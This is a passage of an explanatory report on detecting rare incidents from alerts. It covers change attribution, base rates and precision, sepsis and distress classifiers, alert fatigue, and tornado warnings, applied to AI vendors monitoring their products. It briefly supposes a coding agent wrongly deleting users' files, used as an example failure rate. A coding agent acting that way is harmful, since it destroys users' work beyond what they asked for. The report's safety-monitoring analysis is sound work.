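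The dates fit all three changes, so the vendor can compare customers who have the new version with those who don't. If complaints per session have risen by half in the first group and stayed level in the second, the new version is the likely cause, since the other two changes affected both groups. This comparison is possible only because the vendor released the new version gradually. A similar comparison might have helped Anthropic in spring 2026, when three changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times.

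FBDetect automates this search. It lists changes that went live just before the problem, then ranks them by whether they modified the affected part of the program, whether their descriptions resemble the problem, and how closely their timing matches. Yoon and colleagues report that it suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports. Developers confirmed that the top three suggestions included the right cause in 71 of those. They found only six more causes by hand.

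The researchers also studied 61 real problems for which the system had suggested no cause. In 28, there was no single cause, often because a new feature involved many changes. In another 11, nobody had sent the relevant change to the system. An AI vendor's log therefore needs to include suppliers' changes and changes that seem unimportant, such as routine maintenance. A change in the log is only a possible cause, because a company that releases something every day will always have a recent change to blame.

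### Failures that have no category yet

All these methods need a category of reports to count. If nobody has created one for agents that invent meetings in people's calendars, the complaints may be spread across "wrong answer", "calendar" and "other", with no visible rise in any of them.

*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall et al., 2022) presents MUSES, a system for the same problem in hospitals. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse writes a short description of the symptoms. MUSES first learns 25 common topics from old descriptions. Each topic is a set of words that tend to appear together, such as "vomiting" and "nausea". It then learns 25 more topics from recent descriptions, keeping the old ones fixed and making the new ones as different from them as possible.

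Next it looks for clusters of reports on any new topic within one to three hours, in one hospital or all of them, and among patients of particular ages or one sex. One cluster in the New York data contained nine people who had drunk tainted coffee.

Searching so many groups creates the multiple-testing problem again. MUSES handles it with a *randomisation test*, which repeats the whole search on random versions of the data that contain no real cluster and records the highest score each time. To count as real, a cluster in the actual data must score higher than nearly all of these. Because every random search covers as many groups as the original search, the test automatically corrects for the number of groups.

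The researchers tested MUSES on 28 million hospital visits from 2010 to 2016. Health officials rated its 500 highest-scoring clusters without knowing which method had found them, and judged 320 meaningful, compared with 246 for a keyword-based method. Many of the meaningful clusters, such as those about car accidents, were still of no use to the department. In a second test, officials could tell the system to ignore a topic. With this feedback, it returned three clusters like those they had rejected, compared with 78 without feedback. It also found 49 clusters that they considered highly relevant, compared with 32 without feedback.

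This is good evidence that such a search can produce a manageable list, but it doesn't show how many new threats MUSES missed, since nobody had a complete record of them. The disease surveillance review *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing for Infectious Disease* found only three eligible papers on emerging or unknown diseases.

For AI complaints, the most useful idea may be to keep the old topics fixed and compare recent complaints with them. This would avoid some of the confusion that Clio's changing clusters cause. Today's language models could recognise that "It made up a meeting" and "There's a fake call on my Thursday" describe the same fault.

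### Testing a detector

*EigenEvent* (2014) notes that a detector can have high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate and still detect outbreaks too late to be useful. It recommends plotting the detection delay against the number of false alerts as the threshold changes. The table gives three points on such a curve for the rise from 100 to 108 complaints.

| One false alert every | Delay with a daily limit | Delay with a CUSUM |
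|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| 740 days | 72 days | 14 days |
| 10 years | 253 days | 19 days |

With real data, the vendor can't calculate these delays from a formula and may have too few past incidents to replay, but it can insert simulated incidents. It takes a year of real complaints, adds eight simulated ones a day from a random date, and records when the detector raises an alert. It repeats this hundreds of times, varying the incident's start date, size and shape. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021) calls this common practice in disease surveillance, where the data often contains no labelled outbreaks.

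In one of the larger tests, Noufaily and colleagues simulated seven years of daily counts for 16 kinds of health data, 100 times each, and added outbreaks of four sizes to the last 49 weeks. The table shows the share of non-outbreak days without an alert for each of four methods they tested. The last column converts this share into the average time between false alerts.

| Method | Days correctly without an alert | One false alert every |
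|---|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible (regression on seven-day totals) | 98.1% | 53 days |
| EARS-NB (control chart on seven-day totals) | 96.9% | 32 days |
| RAMMIE (regression on daily counts) | 95.3% | 21 days |
| EARS-C1 (mean of the last seven values) | 92.2% | 13 days |

RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the other accurate methods and was the most likely to detect them at all. But it produced about two and a half times as many false alerts as Farrington Flexible, so some of its speed may come from a more sensitive setting. England's agency was monitoring more than 12,000 series a day. If those series behaved like the simulated ones, RAMMIE would produce about 560 false alerts a day and Farrington Flexible about 230, before any staff assessment.

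Jackson and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by setting each to give one alert per 100 days on real data from the Seattle area. They then added 310 simulated outbreaks, each on many different dates. The best method, a regression that allowed for weekdays, months, holidays and growth, detected 54%, while the simple seven-day method detected 34%. All the methods were best at finding large surges over one or two days, which a doctor would probably notice anyway, and poor at finding slow rises. They didn't test a standard CUSUM, which might have detected slow rises better.

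A vendor can make its own test more realistic by inserting written complaints instead of just raising the counts. This tests whether the filter recognises the complaints and whether the system groups them correctly. The complaints should vary in wording, and some should be vague or misleading, because a detector that finds 50 neat descriptions of a fault may miss 50 real complaints about it.

Simulated incidents can't show what share of alerts will be real. Noufaily and colleagues measured a precision of about 98% or more for every method, but warn that this figure is not very informative because every simulated series contained exactly one outbreak. By contrast, most of a vendor's 1,000 slices will have no incident in a given year.

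## Why are most alerts about rare events false?

Precision depends on how common an event is as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a developer runs a classifier on 10 million conversations to find users who may be in danger, and one conversation in 10,000 warrants concern. The classifier has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be very good for a judgement like this.

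| | Of concern | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 99,990 | 100,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 100,980 alerts, 990 are correct, a precision of about 1%. The classifier flags only 1% of harmless conversations, but there are 9,999 of those for every conversation of concern, so it raises about 100 false alerts for each conversation of concern.

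*Bayes' rule* gives the same answer from the three rates alone:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

= (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0098

The numerator is the share of all conversations that are both of concern and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, also out of all conversations.

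Raising sensitivity to 100% would find ten more real cases but leave precision at about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 9%, and cutting the rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 50%. As a rough guide, a detector that catches nearly every real case needs a false-positive rate as low as the base rate for half of its flags to be real.

Ignoring the base rate is called the *base-rate fallacy*. It's an easy mistake to make here because the classifier labels 99% of conversations correctly. However, a program that never flagged anything would label 99.99% correctly.

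Tests can also hide the problem. On a test set with 1,000 conversations of each kind, the same classifier would flag 990 of the concerning ones and ten of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. A developer might reasonably build such a test set because a random sample of 2,000 conversations would probably contain no real cases. The test properly measures sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but not the precision the classifier would have in live use.

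### Adding a second check

One remedy is to check the flagged items again with a slower, stricter method, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues did with posts on X. Suppose the developer's second check has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It keeps about 940 of the 990 real cases and about 2,000 of the 99,990 false ones, so precision rises to 32%. Together, the two checks find 94% of all real cases.

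This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. They may not, especially if both are language models reading the same text. For example, both could easily flag a novelist's dialogue for a suicidal character. The table shows what happens if the second check is less accurate on the harmless conversations that the first wrongly flagged.

| Harmless conversations flagged by the first check that the second also flags | False flags left | Precision |
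|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 2,000 | 32% |
| All of the 5% that are fiction, and 2% of the rest | 6,900 | 12% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 4% |
| All of them | 99,990 | 0.9% |

In every row, the second check could have a false-positive rate of 2% across all harmless conversations. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 200,000 of them, more than enough to include every harmless conversation the first check flagged. Overlap among the missed real cases, by contrast, helps slightly. If the second check missed all ten of the real cases that the first one missed, the developer would end up with 950 real cases instead of 940.

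The developer should therefore test the second check on conversations that the first one has flagged, not on a random sample. The developer can also give the second check different information, such as the account's history. Erbacher et al. (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should study false positives as closely as they study real detections. Here, the developer might discover the novelists by reading false flags for an hour.

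### Network intrusions and sepsis

In computer security, the argument goes back to a 1999 paper by Stefan Axelsson, which he expanded the following year as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network with about two dozen users, one security officer and a million log entries a day. He grouped those entries into 100,000 events, two of which were intrusions.

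Even a detector that caught both intrusions could raise only one false alarm a day for two-thirds of its alarms to be real, which is a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day and precision would be about 2%. Sensitivity mattered far less. With one false alarm a day, lowering sensitivity from 100% to 70% reduced precision only from 66% to 58%.

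Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target, though he doubted their results would hold on other networks. He had assumed two intrusions a day because he had no good data on how often they happened.

Hospitals do have such data. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

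| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%, and it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Rarity explains only part of the low precision. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, and at that base rate a detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 88%. Epic's model was weak, since patients with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, compared with 7% for patients overall.

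Doctors also learned little from many of the correct alerts. Only 183 of the 843 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so there were about 38 alerts in total for each case where the model might have changed the treatment. An AI developer could make a similar calculation by counting the correct alerts about incidents that staff didn't already know about.

The result depends partly on what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing records and treated sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened. The researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after doctors had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but didn't use the definition that matters to patients.

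Epic has since released a better model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model at the same sites.

Two of those sites show the effect of the base rate in real data. At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the others. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% had sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 4% of the others. MetroHealth's false-positive rate was a third of Oregon's, but its precision was lower (20% versus 26%).

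Precision also depends on what each alert is supposed to predict. Those figures count each visit once and treat an alert as correct if sepsis developed at any time during the visit. When the researchers counted every high score separately, and treated it as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, there were 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

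### Signs of distress in ChatGPT

Some of the harms that AI developers look for are much rarer than sepsis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often users show possible signs of three kinds of mental health problem. The table shows these estimates and the precision that the classifier from the first example (99% sensitivity, 1% false-positive rate) would have at each base rate.

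| | Share of weekly users | Precision | Share of messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 6% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 13% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 13% | 0.03% | 3% |

The suicide figures aren't quite comparable, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or false-positive rate of the system behind its estimates, so the precision figures apply only to the hypothetical classifier.

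Base rates are higher for users than for messages, but each user sends many messages, and each message is another chance for a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. To flag users, the developer would need a stricter rule, such as requiring several flags or reading the whole conversation at once.

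A small share of users can still be a lot of people. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied 0.07% by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and got about 560,000. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* later put the number of weekly users above 900 million, so the total would be more than 630,000 if the share stayed the same. The share may have changed, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved and that small differences in measurement have a large effect on figures like these.

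The invented classifier shows how large that effect can be. It flags 1.01% of conversations when only 0.01% are of concern, so a developer who reported the flagged share would overstate the problem a hundredfold. The standard correction subtracts the expected false flags:

estimated base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the correct false-positive rate of 1%, this gives an estimate of 0.01%. If the developer believes the rate is 0.99%, the estimate doubles to 0.02%, and at 1.01% it falls slightly below zero. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, staff would have to label nearly four million harmless conversations almost perfectly.

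Reading a random sample of flagged conversations takes much less work. In a sample of 1,000, staff would expect to find about ten real cases, enough to estimate precision to within a factor of about two. Multiplying that precision by the share of conversations flagged gives the share of all conversations that the classifier correctly flagged. This excludes conversations of concern that the classifier missed.

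Clear definitions matter here as well. If human labellers wrongly judged one harmless conversation in 1,000 to be of concern, those mistakes would outnumber the real cases in a random sample ten to one.

### When low precision is acceptable

Alerts with a precision of 1% still reduce how much a reviewer has to read. To find one conversation of concern, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 chosen at random, about 102 flagged ones, or about three that a second check with independent errors also flagged. OpenAI similarly says it accepts some false positives in its own detection to find a useful share of the real cases.

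How much precision a system needs depends on how much work it takes to check a flag, how much harm a missed case does, and what happens to the person flagged. A false flag does little harm if it only makes the chatbot display a crisis line's number, but a precision of 1% would be indefensible if each flag sent the police to someone's home. OpenAI's notifications to parents about signs of self-harm fall in between. A false one could frighten a family and expose a teenager's private conversation, but a missed case could end in a death. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

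Critics of low-precision systems are right when nobody has time to check the flags. If the developer's staff can read only 3,000 conversations and choose them at random from the 100,980 that the first check flagged, they will find about 29 of the 1,000 real cases, even if the classifier's sensitivity is high. With the second check, they could read every remaining flag and find 940. OpenAI may have had this problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

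*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies. For example, an AI developer could wait for a second flag on the same account before having someone review the account, but only where a delay is safe.

The 2021 sepsis model is harder to defend on these grounds. Checking eight patients to find one with sepsis might be a good use of a nurse's time, but low precision is easier to accept when a system misses very few cases, and this model missed two-thirds of them.

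### What finding nothing can show

Suppose staff check for missed cases by reading 1,000 unflagged conversations at random, and find none of concern. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations were of concern, the chance of finding none among *n* would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives an upper limit by finding the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

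p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

With 1,000 conversations, the upper limit is 0.3%, or about 29,700 of the 9.9 million unflagged conversations. The classifier found 990 real cases, so based on this sample, its sensitivity could be as low as 3%. To show that sensitivity was at least 90%, staff would have to read about 270,000 unflagged conversations without finding a single case.

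The same rule applies to tests before release. If a coding agent completes 10,000 test sessions without wrongly deleting a file, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean sessions.

Someone also has to notice the failures and report them. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents respond and say they had none, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. If customers report only 6% of wrongly deleted files, which is the median reporting rate for drug reactions, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(0.06*n*). Ten thousand sessions without a complaint would then be compatible with a wrongful deletion in as many as one session in 200.

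The upper limit is not an estimate of how often something happens, although drug regulators sometimes use it as one. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance has companies apply the rule when a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, which can make the side effect look more common than it is. If AI companies had to follow the same guidance, a vendor that tested its agent in 300 sessions would list file deletion at up to 1%, while one that tested an identical agent in 30,000 sessions would list it at up to 0.01%.

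## How do people respond to repeated false alarms?

A reviewer who receives 100 false alerts for every real one may stop reading alerts carefully and miss incidents that the classifier caught. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's response to alerts as they receive more of them, especially false ones. It could affect staff who handle alerts all day, such as nurses, security analysts or an AI developer's safety team, and members of the public who get occasional warnings, such as a warning from the vendor to stop using its coding agent. Most of the evidence on staff comes from hospitals, and most of the evidence on the public is from tornado warnings.

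### Drug alerts and reminders

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary-care clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinics' record system showed them about 1.3 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings that a prescription might interact badly with another drug or an allergy. A typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug warnings.

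A doctor may have a good reason to reject an alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. The researchers couldn't check which rejections were reasonable, so their figures don't show how many dangerous prescriptions went through.

They tested two explanations for the low response. *Cognitive overload* means that people receive too much information, or have too little time and attention, to pick out the alerts that matter. *Desensitisation* means that people respond less to an alert as they get used to it, even when they have time to read it. Sending fewer useless alerts or giving staff less to do would address overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look might help with desensitisation.

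The results fit the overload explanation better, though the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, were also associated with lower acceptance. They made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts. Clinicians who had rejected a drug alert once rejected 99.9% of its repeats.

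If the extra reminders caused the drop in acceptance, adding more could reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 60 per 100 visits. A fourth reminder per visit would lower the acceptance rate to 14%, and the clinician would accept only 56. However, the study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

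Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation by following six new reminders from the month each was introduced. Only the flu vaccine reminder started with a high acceptance rate that then fell, probably because patients who came in later had been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and the researchers cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload is also mixed, as an influential earlier review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians rejected.

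### Alarms in intensive care

Published figures on false alarms from patient monitors vary widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false, and reports that nurses must deal with 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that found more than 900 alarms per patient per day, of which 15.3% were false.

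Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers define a false alarm. A patient's oxygen level may drop and recover within seconds, before anyone could act. The alarm is correct, but it interrupts the nurse without requiring action, and some researchers count it as false.

In a survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff in 2005 and 2006, cited in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, 78% said that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to disable alarms inappropriately. The survey measured opinion, but later research also describes nurses ignoring alarms or turning them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from monitoring systems and classed the effects as mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Such a count gives a small interview study the same weight as a large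 trial, so it shows that the problem is common but not how large it is.

### Alerts with an innocent explanation

Security analysts have a similar difficulty with alerts that are correct but don't matter. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, and then interviewed 21 analysts. Survey respondents confirmed that their tools produced many false positives, but the analysts attributed most of these to *benign triggers*. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation, such as a network scan that an administrator scheduled.

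A more accurate scan detector would not prevent that alert. The schedule has to be available to either the analyst or the tool. Alahmadi and colleagues found that checking such alerts by hand is tedious and can lead to burnout and desensitisation, so missing context can eventually cause fatigue too.

OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, which responders traced to a hacking test, was partly a false alarm. Fatigue may not have influenced the decision to let the test continue, but people who see many benign triggers have good reason to expect another.

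There can also be far more alerts than anyone could read. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. The centre's records for the 20 years to 2022 contained 227 successful attacks, about one a month. At this volume of alerts, analysts are certain to be overloaded, whether or not they also become desensitised.

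Managers may see false alarms differently from their staff. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed both groups at security operations centres and found disagreements that could make the centres less effective. A manager deciding whether to hire another analyst or remove a noisy alert should therefore ask the people who read the alerts.

### Do false tornado warnings make people ignore real ones?

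About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that nobody observes a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in force. Forecasters call this share the *false-alarm ratio*, which equals one minus the precision. Many worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have experienced several false alarms ignore the next warning.

The best-known evidence for this effect is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for tornado strength and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These figures don't show what people did when they heard the warning, and areas with many false alarms might differ from others in ways the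 model left out.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, and less likely to have taken shelter in particular. The researchers urge caution about this result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

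Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such relationship in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. The larger sample makes this hard to dismiss as a failure to detect a small effect. Estimates from the published results suggest that when a county's ratio rises by ten percentage points, the odds of acting (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) fall by about 18% in the telephone survey, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 28%. The online surveys rule out a fall of more than about 6%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, but the two studies also measured different things.

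Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent event, while Lim and colleagues asked people to recall a past tornado, which leaves more room for memory errors. Lim and colleagues also counted collecting supplies as a response, as well as going to a safe place. The false-alarm ratio in their counties averaged about 87%, so it had little room to vary between counties. If people stop paying attention once most warnings are false, a rise from 80% to 90% may not change how they respond.

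Both teams found that people are poor judges of how often warnings are false. In the telephone survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. In the online surveys, the average estimate was 39%. Those who gave higher estimates were more likely to report having taken action. This may be because people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

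Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Missed tornadoes also affected how accurate people thought the system was, so issuing fewer warnings won't necessarily protect trust.

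| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result where false alarms were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio in the area | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio over three years | Action reported within about a month | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Ratio as people perceived it | Action reported within about a month | No clear difference |
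| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio over five years | Action recalled from a past tornado | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Ratio as people perceived it | Action recalled from a past tornado | More action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Errors as people perceived them | Stated response to an imagined warning | Less trust and less action |

Some cry-wolf effect seems likely, because the two studies that found harm from a high actual false alarm ratio used the more direct measures of response. The size of the effect is uncertain, and nobody has explained how the actual ratio could change people's behaviour when they misjudge it so badly.

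Part of the effect of repeated false alarms may be to delay people's response. Nautilus describes a town whose warning siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that at the next alarm she would probably feel panic but wait to find out whether it was real. The simplest measure in the telephone survey counted looking for information as protective action, so it would record her as having responded.

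In the online surveys, relief and gratitude increased the most after a false alarm, while anger didn't change. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 38% said they would second-guess them. The reason for the false alarm may also matter. In the telephone survey, 41% defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% defined it as a warning without good cause. A vendor that withdraws a warning could explain what evidence it had at the time, so that customers are more likely to see the warning as reasonable.

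### When warnings become routine

The public can also get used to frequent warnings. Researchers studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts in Ukraine using anonymised location data from 17 million mobile devices, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023). People moved quickly after an alert, but their response weakened as the war went on.

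*Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* found that neither changes in how people sheltered nor what they had learned about the accuracy of alerts could explain the decline in response. It estimates that public response to alerts prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties, and that a sustained response could have avoided a further 8% to 15% of casualties in the later periods. The paper is better evidence of desensitisation than the clinic study, and it suggests that people can become used to accurate warnings as well as false ones. Government messages that reminded people of the danger increased the response, so the decline was at least partly reversible.

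### Stating a probability in the warning

A false alarm looks less like a mistake if the warning gave the event a 30% chance. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with students who played the manager of a road-maintenance company. On each of 60 simulated winter nights, they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting costs less on average when the chance of freezing is above 20%, since 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

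A computer aid advised the students when to salt the roads. With its threshold set at 20%, which gave the best possible advice, it recommended salt on 45 nights. The roads didn't freeze on 29 of those nights, a false-alarm ratio of 64%. The researchers changed the threshold for other groups, which gave ratios from 53% to 68%.

Reducing the ratio from 64% to 60% did not significantly change how well the students decided or how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing improved both. With the 20% threshold, students who saw only the advice made choices with an expected cost of about $1,050 a night, compared with $991 for those who also saw the probability. Perfect compliance would have cost $920, so adding the probability closed a little under half of the gap.

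The experiment covered only a narrow range of ratios, so it doesn't show that cutting false alarms from 99% to 60% wouldn't help. Seeing a low probability can also discourage people from acting when they should. In an earlier experiment with the same task, students who saw a probability just above the level at which salting was worthwhile salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. Adding advice to the probability prevented this problem.

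Percentages also worked better than colour codes in a simulation of tornado warnings. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues had 489 students decide whether to shelter from 40 storms, with seven forecast updates for each. Students understood the forecasts best, trusted them most and made the best decisions when the forecasts gave a percentage. Colour codes led students to overestimate the chance of a tornado and confuse it with the tornado's strength. Most of the students had probably never experienced a tornado, and none was in danger, so people in a real emergency might respond differently.

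An alert to an AI company's staff could similarly include the share of similar past alerts that were real, such as about three in ten, and a recommendation to check it within an hour. The recommendation matters most for rare, serious harms, where a reviewer might dismiss an alert because only 1% of similar ones were real, even though a missed case could be fatal.

### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to stop sending alerts that nobody needs. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that removed irrelevant drug alerts, after which the share that pharmacists rejected fell from 93% to 86%. That share could have fallen without pharmacists paying more attention. Suppose they reject 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always rejected. They will then reject 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without changing their behaviour. Removing those alerts still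 saves time. To find out whether attention improved, the hospital would have to check whether pharmacists acted on more of the alerts that mattered.

Ancker and colleagues cite experimental evidence that message volume affects attention. In a randomised trial of public health messages to clinicians, each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

Suppressing repeated alerts and grouping related ones both reduce the number of alerts, often greatly, as with Epic's newer sepsis model and Meta's FBDetect. Feedback also helped in the MUSES test, where few clusters came back on topics that health officials had rejected. These tests measured what reached staff, but not whether staff then read the remaining alerts more carefully.

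Hospitals have also tried sorting alerts into tiers, so that only the most serious ones interrupt staff, and requiring doctors to give a reason when they reject a serious alert. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), both are feasible, but the evidence comes from single sites. Requiring a reason adds work to every rejection, so it could worsen overload if a hospital used it for minor alerts.

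Timing is easier to change. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The reminders in the New York clinics usually appeared at that moment too, which may be partly why acceptance was low. The coding agent's vendor might apply this by showing an alert about a faulty update to the person responsible for releasing it to more customers, at the time they are deciding whether to do so.

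Showing the reasons for an alert seems sensible, and the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed wanted this, but the kind of explanation matters. In another version of the road-salting task, explaining the rule behind the advice improved neither decisions nor trust. A description of how the threshold works is probably less useful to a reviewer than the evidence from the case itself, such as the five complaints and the version they have in common.

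The reasons staff record for their verdicts can also be unreliable. In a field study with 12 security staff, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that 83% of verdicts on alerts were right, but the staff rarely gave correct reasons for them. A team could use such verdicts to estimate precision roughly, but would need to check the reasons before using them to rewrite its detection rules.

### Letting software discard alerts

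Software can also reduce the load by triaging alerts. The 2026 review of drug alerts describes machine-learning systems that learn how each doctor responds and suppress the alerts that doctor would probably reject. These too have been feasible at single sites. But if a tired doctor has been rejecting important alerts along with useless ones, the software will learn to hide both.

A language model that judges each alert by its content wouldn't necessarily copy such habits, but it would still discard some real cases. Whether using it is worthwhile depends on how many real cases the staff were already missing. Suppose a team receives 3,000 alerts, of which 30 are real. If the model discards 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the real ones, 297 false alerts and 27 real ones remain.

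| | Real cases found from all 3,000 alerts | Real cases found from the 324 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded staff, who catch 60% from the long list and 90% from the short one | 18 | 24 |
| Careful staff, who catch 95% from either list | 28 or 29 | 25 or 26 |

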